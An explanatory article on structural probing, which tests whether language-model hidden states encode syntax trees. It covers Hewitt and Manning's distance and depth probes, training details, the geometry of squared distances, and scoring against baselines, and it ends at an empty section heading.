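# Structural probing of neural language models: recovering syntax from hidden states, and what the results show

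## What structural probing asks of a language model

Structural probing tests whether the internal vectors of a neural language model contain the grammatical structure of the sentences it processes. A language model is a neural network trained to predict words in text. Linguists draw the structure of a sentence as a tree in which words attach to other words, but the network holds only lists of numbers. To compare the two, Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, proposed looking for a linear map (multiplication by a fixed matrix) that places the vectors of a sentence so that words close together in the tree are also close together in space. They found such maps for ELMo and BERT, two widely used models of the time, but not for a set of simpler baselines. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, later trained structural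 probes on 32 models.

A high score from such a probe can mean several things, and most disputes about the method concern which of them a given experiment has shown.

### Hidden states

A language model first splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. At this point, *store* has the same vector in every sentence. The model then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. BERT and GPT are transformers. In each of their layers, an attention step adds some information from other tokens' vectors to each token's vector, and a feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) describe each token as having one running vector, which every step reads from and adds to.

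A token's hidden state is the vector that a model computes for it at a given layer. BERT-base has 12 layers, with 768 numbers in each hidden state, and BERT-large has 24 layers, with 1,024. Each word therefore has a dozen or more vectors, and anyone reporting a probing study has to specify which layer they examined. When a model splits a word into pieces, researchers usually average the pieces' hidden states, as Hewitt and Manning did for BERT, because the syntax trees used for comparison are defined over whole words.

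Models differ in how much of the sentence a hidden state can draw on. BERT is a masked model, trained to restore blanked-out tokens from the words on both sides. GPT is a left-to-right model, trained to predict each token from the tokens before it. Take the sentence *The chef who ran to the store was out of food*, from Hewitt's account of the method, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* (Stanford NLP). In BERT, the hidden state for *chef* can carry information about *was*, six words later. In GPT it cannot, because the model computes that state from *The chef* alone. Any record of the link between the two words must be in the hidden state for *was*, or in what the state for *chef* implies about a verb to come.

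Neither kind of model receives trees as input or learns to produce them, but Stanford NLP argues that knowing syntax helps a model predict words. Suppose that the sentence about the chef opens a story. A next sentence in which the chef stocks up on ingredients and returns to the restaurant is much more likely than one in which he finds no food and goes to another store. Yet the opening sentence contains the consecutive words *the store was out of food*, and a model that concluded from them that the store had no food would favour the wrong continuation. This argument is a reason to look for syntax, but it doesn't show that syntax is there, because a network might predict well by other means.

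Much of the evidence comes from BERT. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 papers on syntax in transformer models. BERT alone accounts for 30% of their results, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%.

### Dependency trees and treebanks

Syntax is the way words combine into phrases and sentences. This structure is not visible in the string of words, so linguists infer it from several kinds of evidence. Ambiguity is the easiest kind to appreciate. *Schrödinger's Tree* (Kulmizev and Nivre, 2021) gives the classic example *she saw the man with the telescope*, which has two meanings because the same sequence of words can have two structures.

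A dependency tree represents this structure by attaching every word except one, the root, to another word. The attached word is called the dependent, and the word it attaches to is its head. In the chef sentence, the root is *was*, and its subject, *chef*, attaches directly to it. *Store* is inside the relative clause that describes the chef. The table gives one standard analysis in full.

| Word | Position | Head | Tree depth |
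|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | chef | 2 |
| chef | 2 | was | 1 |
| who | 3 | ran | 3 |
| ran | 4 | chef | 2 |
| to | 5 | ran | 3 |
| the | 6 | store | 5 |
| store | 7 | to | 4 |
| was | 8 | none (root) | 0 |
| out | 9 | was | 1 |
| of | 10 | out | 2 |
| food | 11 | of | 3 |

Tree depth is the number of edges between a word and the root. Tree distance is the number of edges on the path between any two words, and linear distance is how many positions apart they are in the sentence. *Store* and *was* are adjacent, so their linear distance is 1, but the path between them runs through *to*, *ran* and *chef*, so their tree distance is 4. *Chef* and *was* have a linear distance of 6 but a tree distance of 1.

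The distances between words and the depth of each word are enough to rebuild a dependency tree. Two words share an edge when their tree distance is 1, so the distances determine every edge but not its direction. Depth gives the direction, because the deeper word of a connected pair is the dependent. Vectors also have distances and lengths, and Hewitt and Manning's method tests whether these match the distances and depths in the tree.

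The trees come from a treebank, a corpus of sentences annotated with their syntax. For English, researchers usually use the *Wall Street Journal* part of the Penn Treebank. Its annotators marked phrase structure, which groups words into nested phrases, and researchers use rules to convert this to dependencies. By convention, sections 02–21 are for training, 22 for development and 23 for testing. Vigneaux and colleagues count 42 types of dependency relation in the training and development sections. Agarwal and colleagues used the same corpus but took their trees from an automatic parser, so their reference trees can contain the parser's mistakes.

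A treebank tree also reflects a linguist's analysis of the sentence. In the table above, *to* is the head of *store*. Universal Dependencies, a scheme that favors content words as heads, attaches *store* directly to *ran*, which reduces the tree distance between *chef* and *store* from 3 to 2. Kulmizev and Nivre warn that a result obtained with one scheme depends on the assumption that the scheme's analysis is correct.

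### Probes before 2019

A probe is a small supervised model trained to predict some property of a text from another model's hidden states. The experimenter runs annotated sentences through the language model, stores the hidden states, trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. The language model stays frozen, so training changes only the probe's weights. As Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) explain in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, training that also adjusted the language model might rearrange its hidden states to suit the task. The experiment would then measure what BERT can learn from a treebank instead of what it had learned from plain text.

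Early probes mostly tested for properties of single words. A part-of-speech probe, for example, takes the hidden state for *ran* and is trained to predict "verb". In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) extended this to relations between words and called it edge probing. For dependencies, their probe took the hidden states of a word and its true head and classified the relation, such as subject or object. It reached an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 95.1 on BERT-base, compared with 80.1 on BERT's context-free starting vectors. For parts of speech, the scores were 96.7 and 88.4. The difference between the two scores matters more than the higher score, because much of the answer can be predicted from the words alone.

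But edge probing supplies the link between words that a parser has to find. The probe is given that *chef* depends on *was* and only has to name the relation, so it doesn't have to choose *chef* over *store*. Other work came closer to testing for whole trees. Hewitt and Manning mention one probe that predicted only the maximum depth of a sentence's tree, and another that extracted phrase-structure trees but was too complex to test any very definite idea of how the model stores them.

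In 2019, Hewitt and Manning criticized existing methods for not testing whether hidden states represent entire syntax trees. Their structural probe tests this by requiring one linear map, the same for all sentences, to bring the squared distance between every pair of words close to their distance in the tree. For an 11-word sentence, the map must fit 55 pairs at once. Hewitt and Manning conceded that a deep network would almost certainly parse more accurately than a linear map, but they wanted to test a specific hypothesis, which could prove false, about the geometry of the hidden states.

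### Evidence from behaviour

An older way to investigate syntax in a network is to examine its predictions and ignore its hidden states. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, used subject-verb agreement. After *The keys to the cabinet*, English requires *are*, because the subject is *keys*. *Cabinet* is an attractor, a noun near the verb that could be mistaken for its subject. A network that matches the verb to the most recent noun will choose *is*.

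Linzen and colleagues tested LSTMs, recurrent networks that process a sentence one word at a time and carry a running state forward. An LSTM trained directly to predict whether the verb was singular or plural made errors in only 0.83% of cases. Most sentences are easy, though, and even a baseline given only the nouns was wrong in fewer than 5%. The LSTM's error rate rose to about 6% when the last noun before the verb was an attractor, a noun that differs in number from the subject, and to 17.6% with four attractors. An LSTM trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the hard cases, and they concluded that word prediction is not a sufficient training signal for this kind of syntax.

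Later work overturned this conclusion. Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018), in *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*, ran the same test and found that LSTMs pass it if they have enough capacity. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, made the test harder by replacing the content words of real sentences with random words of the same grammatical form, so that a network could not rely on which nouns usually go with which verbs, such as "dogs" with "bark". LSTMs trained on word prediction alone chose the right form in 85.5% of the Italian nonsense sentences, compared with 92.1% of the originals. In English the figures were 74.1% and 81.0%, though from only 41 original sentences. Kulmizev and Nivre argue that one sound positive result is enough to show that a network can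 learn something, but that repeated failures do not show that it cannot.

Agreement tests have the great advantage of measuring something the model does, but they reveal little about how the model does it. A network that made every verb agree with the first noun in the sentence would choose the correct verb form after *the keys to the cabinet* without representing the sentence's tree structure. Better test sets exclude that shortcut, but each excludes only the shortcuts its designers thought of. Agreement is also only a small part of grammar.

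Probes, by contrast, examine the hidden states directly and cover the whole tree, but they don't measure behaviour. Hewitt and Manning saw a possible connection between the two. In the tree, the subject is one edge from its verb and every attractor is further away, so a model that represents the tree has information that would explain correct agreement. Stanford NLP illustrates this with four or five sentences in which the probe, applied to BERT-large, keeps subject and verb close even as more plural nouns separate them. It does so even when the verb has the wrong number, so the closeness probably doesn't come only from both words being singular. These examples are too few to settle the question, and Stanford NLP presents them only as a suggestion.

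### Three claims behind one score

If a structural probe recovers most of the tree edges in sentences outside its training set, the weakest claim this can support is that syntax is decodable from the model, meaning that a stated kind of probe can recover it from the hidden states. Establishing this requires unseen sentences and suitable baselines. Stanford NLP acknowledges that decodability is a proxy for the question of interest, which is whether the model has learned syntax, because the experiment only tests whether the model encodes syntax in a form that this probe can extract. A failed probe does not show that the information is absent, since it may be present in a form that a linear map cannot extract. The literature supports decodability better than it supports stronger claims. Graichen and colleagues coded the outcomes of 147 probing-based studies and found that 85% reported recovering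 syntactic information, although they note that publication bias may have raised the figure.

Decoding syntactic structure from hidden states does not by itself show that the model computed that structure. The probe trains on thousands of correct trees, so it may learn to parse from them and use the hidden states only as a record of which words are present. This objection concerns the probe's capacity, so researchers test it by checking whether the same probe can also learn labels unrelated to language.

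The hidden states may instead carry a cue that correlates with trees, such as word order or part of speech. In the chef sentence, joining each word to the next gives seven of the ten edges correctly, but it wrongly joins *store* to *was*, the one place where the example calls for syntax. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) raises this concern about the whole line of work, because researchers have mostly reported aggregate scores on natural text, which leave it unclear whether the probes find abstract syntax or rely on heuristic and statistical factors. Controlling the probe's capacity does not rule out such cues, because a very simple probe can read a very simple cue. Ruling them out requires sentences in which following the cue would give the wrong tree.

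The strongest claim is that the model uses the structure when it predicts words. Even syntax that the model has computed could sit in its hidden states without affecting the output. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether models with good probe scores also have good grammar by comparing the scores with accuracy on BLiMP, a benchmark of paired sentences in which the model should assign the grammatical one the higher probability. Across their 32 models, the structural probe's score had no statistically significant relation to overall accuracy and explained about 5% of its variance. A probe score is therefore not a reliable predictor of grammatical performance, although this result does not show that any one model ignores the trees.

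What a probe can decode and what a model uses can also differ within a single model. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, used sentences like *John promised Mary to leave*, where John, not the nearer noun, is the one leaving. When asked who was leaving, the small model Qwen3-0.6B Instruct preferred the right name in 25% of such cases, while a linear probe on its hidden states could pick the right name in 90%. The probe is a two-way classifier, not a structural probe. The benchmark has only 48 items, and the 90% is the best result over many layers and combinations of inputs, so the true gap may be smaller. Still, the result is a reason not to infer that a model uses information just because a probe can decode it.

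Evidence that a model uses the syntactic information in its hidden states has to come from an intervention, in which the experimenter alters those states and observes whether the model's output changes as the syntactic account predicts. Such experiments are much rarer than probing studies. Graichen and colleagues found that only 19% of the work they reviewed used interventional methods.

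## Building and training the distance and depth probes

Training a probe takes a treebank, a frozen language model and one matrix of weights. The researcher computes tree distances from the treebank, runs its sentences through the model, matches the model's tokens to the treebank's words, fits the matrix, and recovers a tree from the distances it predicts. The work needs little hardware. In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, Chen and Chin (2026) trained and evaluated probes at every layer of 13 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, in under two hours on one GPU.

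### From treebank to word vectors

A short program can compute the target distances and depths from the trees in a treebank. Vigneaux and colleagues count 800,466 edges between words in the training sections of the Penn Treebank, excluding punctuation. Chen and Chin used the English Web Treebank, which follows Universal Dependencies and has 16,622 hand-annotated sentences from blogs, online journals and other websites. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* used the same corpus but dropped sentences that contained web or email addresses or whose words did not line up with the model's tokens, which left 11,827 for training.

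Treebank size matters when a study compares languages, because a probe trained on more sentences may score higher for that reason alone. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (White, Pimentel and colleagues, 2021) roughly controls for this by using at most 12,000 sentences from each of six treebanks.

The language model stays frozen, so it needs to process each sentence only once. The researcher saves the hidden states from every layer and trains all the probes on them. Treebanks don't store ordinary prose, so the text needs some care. The Penn Treebank, for example, splits *don't* into *do* and *n't* and replaces brackets with codes. Vigneaux and colleagues gave their models natural sentences, without these codes and extra spaces, and matched the tokens to the treebank afterwards.

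Averaging the hidden states of a word's pieces is simple, although Hewitt and Manning regarded their BERT scores as a lower bound because of it. Matching tokens to words is harder. Vigneaux and colleagues recorded which characters of the natural sentence each token covers, then aligned those characters with the treebank's version by finding the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. They then represented each treebank word by a weighted average of the hidden states of the tokens that cover its characters.

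Aligning a model's tokens with the treebank's words can limit what a probe recovers. A model may represent *cannot* as a single token, while the Penn Treebank splits it into *can* and *not*. Both words then have the same vector, so any distance probe will predict that they are 0 edges apart.

### The two probes

Let hᵢ be the hidden state of the i-th word at some layer, a vector of m numbers. The distance probe is a matrix B with k rows and m columns, which maps hᵢ to a vector of k numbers. The predicted distance between two words is the squared distance between their mapped vectors:

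d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

The probe subtracts one hidden state from the other, multiplies the difference by B, squares each of the k resulting numbers and adds the squares. The entries of B are its only parameters.

Multiplying out the formula gives (hᵢ − hⱼ)ᵀ BᵀB (hᵢ − hⱼ), so B affects the prediction only through the product BᵀB. Rotating the mapped space changes B but does not change this product or any distance. Two training runs can therefore produce different matrices that give identical predictions, so it is a mistake to interpret individual rows of B.

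Training adjusts B by gradient descent to minimise the difference between predicted and true distances:

Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢ,ⱼ | d_T(wᵢ, wⱼ) − d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² |

Here d_T is the tree distance, |s| is the number of words in sentence s, and the inner sum runs over all |s|² ordered pairs. Dividing by |s|² keeps long sentences from dominating, since a 40-word sentence has 780 distinct pairs of words and the sentence about the chef has only 55.

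Published versions of this formula differ, which matters to anyone implementing it. Stanford NLP prints the loss without the absolute value, and training on that version could lower the loss without limit by making B larger. White and colleagues print the distance without the square.

An error of one edge adds the same amount to the loss whether the two words are one edge apart or ten. In the chef sentence, only 10 of the 55 word pairs are tree edges, so the probe trains mostly on distances between words that are not directly connected.

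The researcher converts the predicted distances into a tree by computing the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the words at the lowest total distance. Kruskal's algorithm, which *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* uses, goes through the pairs from the closest to the most distant and joins each pair unless earlier joins already connect the two words. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) uses Prim's algorithm, which finds the same tree unless some distances are tied. If the predictions are exact, the result is the true tree, because every true edge has length 1 and all other pairs are at least 2 apart. Inexact predictions still produce a tree, whereas a simpler rule, such as joining every pair with a predicted distance below 1.5, could leave some words unattached and join others in a loop. Researchers usually score the tree by its UUAS, the share of true edges it contains.

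The spanning tree has no directions, so it does not show which word of a pair is the head. For this, Hewitt and Manning trained a depth probe, a separate matrix that predicts the depth of a word as the squared length of its mapped vector, ‖Bhᵢ‖². Its loss has the same form, with one term per word instead of one per pair:

Σₛ (1/|s|) Σᵢ | depth(wᵢ) − ‖Bhᵢ‖² |

The deeper word of each connected pair is then the dependent. The true depths of two connected words differ by exactly 1, so the predictions only have to be in the right order. But if the probe predicts that a word is deeper than both its head and its own dependent, comparing depths edge by edge gives that word two heads. One way to avoid this is to take the word with the smallest predicted depth as the root and point every edge away from it, which always gives a proper tree.

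### A worked example

In the sentence *The cat chased mice*, the root is *chased*, *cat* and *mice* attach to it, and *The* attaches to *cat*. Suppose a very small model has hidden states of four numbers. The first three record the tree, and the fourth is 3 for nouns and 0 for other words.

| Word | Hidden state | Tree depth |
|---|---|---|
| The | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| cat | (1, 0, 0, 3) | 1 |
| chased | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
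| mice | (0, 0, 1, 3) | 1 |

The noun coordinate stands for everything a hidden state contains besides syntax. It swamps the other three, as the raw squared distances show.

| Pair | Tree distance | Raw squared distance | Squared distance after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The, cat | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| cat, chased | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| chased, mice | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| The, chased | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| cat, mice | 2 | 2 | 2 |
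| The, mice | 3 | 12 | 3 |

Without a probe, Kruskal's algorithm first joins *The* to *chased* and *cat* to *mice*, each at a distance of 2, and both edges are wrong. It then needs one more edge to connect the two pairs. The three shortest candidates, all at 10, are the three true edges, so one of the tree's three edges will be right whichever it picks. The raw lengths are also misleading. The squared length of *cat* is 10 and that of *The* is 2, so *cat* would look like the dependent of *The*.

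Now let B be the matrix that keeps the first three coordinates and drops the fourth:

B = [1 0 0 0; 0 1 0 0; 0 0 1 0]

The distances in the last column match the tree distances, and the spanning tree contains all three true edges. The squared lengths of the mapped vectors are 2, 1, 0 and 1, which match the word depths. Here one matrix works as both probes because *chased*, the root, lies at the origin. In real hidden states the root may not lie there, and the two probes are separate matrices.

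Suppose training starts with a matrix that leaves the first three coordinates unchanged and multiplies the fourth by a number w, initially 1. The predicted distance between a noun and a word of another class is then wrong by 9w². There are four such pairs, and the sum counts each twice, so the loss for this sentence is 72w²/16, or 4.5w². Gradient descent lowers the loss by shrinking w towards 0, and the spanning tree becomes correct as soon as w falls below 1/3. At w = 0.3, for example, the true edges have a predicted length of 1.81, which is well above the correct value of 1 but less than the 2 predicted for the closest pairs that are not edges. A probe can therefore recover a tree perfectly while its predicted distances are still inaccurate.

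### Why the distance is squared

Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because doing so worked considerably better in practice. They did not know why, but suggested that it might have to do with the gradients during training. A squared distance is not strictly a distance, because it can violate the triangle inequality. If three points lie in a line, one unit apart, the squared distance between the outer two is 4, but the squared distances between neighbors add up to only 2. Hewitt and Manning pointed out that this does not affect the recovered tree. The spanning tree depends only on the order of the predictions, which stays the same when you take their square roots.

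Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, explained the square geometrically. Ordinary Euclidean distances can't represent a branching tree. In the sentence about the chef, *chef* is one edge from each of *The*, *ran* and *was*, and these three are two edges from one another. For ordinary distances to match these counts, *chef* must lie exactly halfway between *The* and *ran* on a straight line. It must also lie halfway between *The* and *was*, which puts *ran* and *was* at the same point, although they should be 2 apart. Every branching tree contains this arrangement, so ordinary distances can represent only a tree that forms a single chain.

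With squared distances, every tree fits exactly. The construction places the root at the origin and gives each edge its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. Each word lies one unit from its head, in the direction of the edge between them. In the example, the first three coordinates correspond to the edges from *chased* to *cat*, from *cat* to *The*, and from *chased* to *mice*, in that order. The path from *The* to *mice* takes one step along each of the three. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between the ends of a path of perpendicular unit steps is the number of steps, which is the tree distance. A tree of n words has n − 1 edges, so it needs n − 1 dimensions.

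Coenen and colleagues also proved that no power smaller than 2 works for all trees, because some words have too many neighbours. A word's neighbours all lie one unit from it, on a sphere, and should be equally far from one another, but there is a limit to how far apart they can be. If tree distance had to equal distance to the power 1.5, the neighbours would have to be about 1.59 apart, which is impossible for five or more. As the number of neighbours grows, the limit falls towards √2, the separation that squared distances require. Powers above 2 also allow every tree to fit, but Coenen and colleagues knew of no simple description of the resulting shapes.

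This explains why a squared distance is a sensible target, but not how a language model would come to arrange its vectors this way. In a companion note to the paper, Google's PAIR research group suggested one possibility. In a space with many dimensions, randomly chosen vectors are nearly perpendicular. A model could therefore approximate the construction by placing each word at its head's position plus a random vector, without coordinating directions across the sentence, though no one has shown that BERT does this.

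*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), a survey, mentions another possible explanation, that each type of syntactic relation has its own direction. This explanation can't be complete. In *The cat chased the mice*, the two determiners are four edges apart. If the step from a noun to its determiner were always the same vector, the two determiner steps would cancel, and the squared distance would be 2 instead of 4. Each edge therefore needs some component that it doesn't share with other edges of its type.

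The vectors of a real model only approximate the ideal shape. Coenen and colleagues applied Hewitt and Manning's probe to layer 16 of BERT-large and measured the average squared edge length for each grammatical relation. These averages would all be 1 in the ideal case, but they ranged from around 1.2 for relations such as the one between a verb and its particle to 2.5 for others, including the one between a passive verb and its auxiliary. Prepositions were closer than expected to the words they relate to. They thought the differences might come from something other than syntax, such as linear distance, or that BERT might represent a tree whose edges have different weights. The construction allows for such a tree, since an edge of weight 2 can be represented by a step of length √2.

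### How many dimensions

The rank k limits the number of dimensions the probe can use. Hewitt and Manning used a square B in most of their experiments, which for BERT-large is a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix. When they varied the rank, they found no further gain in accuracy beyond 64 or 128 dimensions. Vigneaux and colleagues fixed k at 64, as did Chen and Chin. This gives a probe on BERT-base 49,152 parameters, compared with 589,824 for a square matrix.

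Probe accuracy levelled off at about the same rank for all three models that Hewitt and Manning compared, and they left the reason open. It may have as much to do with the trees as with the models. An exact copy of a tree of n words takes n − 1 dimensions whatever the model, so 64 dimensions are enough for sentences of up to 65 words. Hewitt and Manning computed their distance correlations only on sentences of 5 to 50 words, partly because longer ones are rare in the test data. A probe of rank 10 can copy exactly only trees of up to 11 words and has to approximate the rest. The rank at which accuracy levels off is therefore a risky measure of how much of a model's space encodes syntax.

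### Which vectors to read

A matrix that fits one layer may not fit the next, so researchers train a separate probe for each. Vigneaux and colleagues read the running vector after every step within a layer. This gave them 26 reading points for BERT-base, two before the first layer and two in each of the 12 layers. The best point was after the attention step of the eighth layer, which a study of whole layers would have missed.

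A researcher who reports a single layer should choose it using the development sentences, as Vigneaux and colleagues did, because the best test score among dozens of probes is likely to be partly due to luck. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* chose layer 16 of each of its three models in advance, based on earlier work. Chen and Chin objected to reporting only the best layer because different effects can peak at different layers. They reported the share of layers at which an effect appeared.

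For models such as GPT-2, the researcher must also choose whether to train the probe on hidden states before or after layer normalisation. This operation subtracts the mean of a token's vector from each of its numbers, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each number by a learned gain and adds a learned shift. BERT normalises the running vector itself after every step, so its hidden states are already normalised. GPT-2 normalises only the copy passed to the next step and leaves the running vector unchanged, so both versions are available.

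The distance probe can account for most of the difference between the raw and normalised vectors. The shift cancels when the probe subtracts one hidden state from another, and B can reproduce the gain and the mean subtraction because both are the same linear operation for every word. B cannot reproduce the division by the standard deviation, because each token has its own. Vigneaux and colleagues compared the two versions on GPT-2. Probes on the raw running vector reached a peak UUAS of 0.7755, and probes on the normalised version reached 0.7741. Averaged over all reading points, the normalised version scored 0.005 lower, and the two differed by more than 0.015 only at the deepest points, where the running vectors grow sharply in length. Vigneaux and colleagues trained only one probe at each point, so the small difference between the peaks could be chance. A study of middle layers can use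 either version, as long as it reports which one it used.

The depth probe is more sensitive to shifts in the hidden states than the distance probe. It uses the hidden state itself rather than a difference between two, so adding a constant to every vector changes the predicted depths but not the distances. Standardising the hidden states before training, as Chen and Chin did for their distance probes, introduces such a shift because it subtracts the corpus average from every vector. This moves the origin from which a depth probe measures.

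### Training settings

Hewitt and Manning used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, and checked the loss on the development sentences after each epoch (one pass through the training data). Whenever the loss failed to reach a new minimum, they restarted the optimiser with a learning rate ten times smaller. Later studies have kept the general approach but changed the numerical settings.

| Study | Training corpus | Learning rate | Batch size | Maximum epochs |
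|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hewitt and Manning | Penn Treebank | 0.001 | 20 | 40 |
| Vigneaux and colleagues | Penn Treebank | 0.001 | 20 | 40 |
| *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* | English Web Treebank | 0.005 | 200 | 30 |
| Chen and Chin | English Web Treebank | 0.001 | 256 | 100 |

These settings affect how close the optimiser gets to the best B, but not what a matrix of a given rank can express. They should be the same for every model and layer being compared, since otherwise the training could cause a difference in scores. Vigneaux and colleagues changed only the number of columns in B between models, and at each reading point they kept the probe version with the lowest development loss. They listed the single training run per point as a limitation, because one run does not show how much scores vary between runs or between splits of the corpus. Training a probe takes so little compute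 that there is little reason not to do several runs.

### What the probe tests

The distance probe tests the hypothesis that, for a given model and layer, a single matrix B makes ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² close to the number of tree edges between words i and j, for every pair of words in every sentence.

The hypothesis would be almost empty if each sentence could have its own matrix. When a sentence has no more words than the hidden states have dimensions, and no word's vector can be derived from the others, a B with enough rows can produce any set of distances that points in space can have. The four vectors in the example meet these conditions, so some other matrix would fit them perfectly to a wrong tree, with *The* attached to *mice*. The fit becomes informative only when the same B also gives the right distances in thousands of other sentences, including some outside the training set.

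A parser trained on the same hidden states would test a much looser claim, that some function of the vectors produces correct trees. A parser with its own layers can combine information from all the words in a sentence, and may compute an attachment that none of the hidden states encodes. The structural probe cannot do this, because its prediction for a pair of words, such as *store* and *was* in the chef sentence, depends only on the hidden states of those two words. The relative clause between *chef* and *was* affects the distance between *store* and *was*, so for the probe to predict that distance correctly, the model must already have encoded the clause's effect in one or both of their vectors.

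This also excludes vectors that ignore context. The chef sentence contains *the* twice, and the two occurrences are five edges apart. If the model ignores capitalization, both have the same context-free vector, so the predicted distance between them is 0 for every B.

A parser also has to satisfy fewer constraints than the structural probe. Hewitt and Manning's reviewers pointed out that one could simply probe for heads, using a parser that scores each possible pair of head and dependent. Such a parser succeeds if it scores the right head for each word above the wrong ones, and it doesn't predict how far apart *store* and *was* are. The structural probe has to place them 4 apart, and it can't set this distance independently, because all 55 distances in the sentence come from the positions of 11 points.

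Hewitt and Manning saw another advantage in using distances. A parser trained to find heads has to follow the treebank's decision in disputed cases, such as whether a preposition or its noun should attach to the verb. These decisions have little effect on the distances between most words, so a model whose hidden states reflect a different analysis can still come close to the target distances.

The hypothesis restricts the form of the map, but the probe still needs a full set of correct trees to train on. A reviewer of *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* objected that a probe trained with a tree constraint could not show whether it had discovered the trees organically. The paper replied that the structural probe is open to the same criticism, because its distance matrices come from the same trees. The hypothesis also doesn't specify how close the fit must be. No real model fits exactly, so a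 score is meaningful only when compared with the score of the same kind of probe on vectors that contain no parse.

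## Scoring a probe against baselines

Hewitt and Manning used four scores, two for the distance probe and two for the depth probe. They also trained the same probes on vectors that contain useful information about a sentence but no parse of it. The best of these baselines recovered 59.8% of the tree edges, so a probe's score means little unless it is compared with the baselines.

### The four scores

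Vigneaux and colleagues write UUAS, the share of true edges that the predicted tree contains, as

UUAS = Σₛ |Eₛ ∩ Êₛ| / Σₛ |Eₛ|

where Eₛ is the set of edges in the true tree of sentence s, and Êₛ is the set in the predicted tree. The formula pools the edges of all sentences, so long sentences count for more than short ones. Suppose a probe finds all 5 edges of a 6-word sentence and 20 of the 40 edges of a 41-word sentence. Its pooled score is 25 out of 45, or 56%, but the average of its two sentence scores is 75%. A study should say which of these it reports, and how it treats punctuation. Hewitt and Manning ignored punctuation for UUAS, as is standard in parsing.

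UUAS doesn't measure an edge's direction or type. A probe that joins *chef* to *was* gets full credit for that edge even if the predicted depths make *was* the dependent. Parsers are usually scored on stricter measures, such as the unlabelled attachment score (UAS), which *We can still parse using syntactic rules* (2026) defines as the share of words whose head the parser identifies correctly. A UUAS of 80 is therefore a weaker result than a UAS of 80. *Framework and Resources for Natural Language Parser Evaluation* (2007) ranks UAS among the most important word-level measures, along with the labelled attachment score, which counts only links that are completely correct.

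UUAS also weights every edge equally, so common relations dominate the score. In the test section of the Penn Treebank, Vigneaux and colleagues count 47,332 edges between words. About 23% of them connect a preposition to its object or to the word that the prepositional phrase modifies. Subjects account for 9%. Adverbial clauses, such as *because I forgot them*, account for 0.8%, so a probe could miss all of them and lose less than one point.

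UUAS also does not measure how accurate the predicted distances used to derive the edges are. *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More* (2024) therefore adds the ratio of predicted to true distance for each pair of words, which is 1 when the prediction is exact.

The second score, the distance correlation, covers all pairs of words. For each word, it ranks the other words in the sentence by predicted distance and again by true distance, then compares the two rankings with Spearman's correlation coefficient. The coefficient is 1 if the rankings agree, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Hewitt and Manning averaged it first over sentences of the same length, then over all lengths from 5 to 50 words, so each length has equal weight however few sentences it has.

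The other two scores are for the depth probe. Root accuracy is the share of sentences in which the word with the smallest predicted depth is the true root, so it depends on only one word per sentence. The depth correlation is Spearman's coefficient between the predicted and true depths of all the words in a sentence, averaged by length in the same way. Many different trees have the same depths, so even a perfect correlation does not show which word attaches to which.

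### Scoring one sentence

*The mouse by the cat moves* is a shorter version of a sentence in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*. In Universal Dependencies, its edges are The–mouse, mouse–moves, cat–mouse, by–cat and the–cat. The subject is *mouse*, and *cat* is an attractor next to the verb. The table gives scores for three possible predicted trees, with distances measured along each tree's edges.

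| Predicted tree | Edges | Correct edges | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right chain | The–mouse, mouse–by, by–the, the–cat, cat–moves | 2 of 5 | 0.12 |
| Verb joined to both nouns | The–mouse, mouse–moves, cat–moves, the–cat, by–mouse | 3 of 5 | 0.30 |
| Verb joined only to the attractor | The–mouse, cat–mouse, cat–moves, by–cat, the–cat | 4 of 5 | 0.63 |

The tree that joins the verb to both nouns has the subject right but the prepositional phrase wrong. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* found that real probes tend to make this kind of error, linking the verb to both the subject and the attractor and missing the edge between the preposition and its noun.

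The tree with four correct edges attaches the verb to *cat* instead of *mouse*, which is the mistake agreement tests are designed to catch. It still gets the higher value on both scores. Only a separate score for subject edges can show whether a probe finds subjects.

The score also depends on the annotation scheme. Hewitt and Manning used Stanford Dependencies, in which *by* is the head of *cat*, so the true tree contains by–mouse instead of cat–mouse. Against this tree, the chain has three correct edges, the tree with the verb joined to both nouns has four, and the tree with the verb joined only to the attractor has three. This reverses the ranking of the two trees that are not chains, even though the predictions are the same. UUAS figures from treebanks with different schemes are therefore not directly comparable.

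The depth scores can disagree in a similar way. The true depths in this sentence are 0 for *moves*, 1 for *mouse*, 2 for *The* and *cat*, and 3 for *by* and *the*. A probe that swaps the depths of *moves* and *mouse* but gets the rest right has a depth correlation of 0.94, even though it identifies the wrong root.

### When distances and trees disagree

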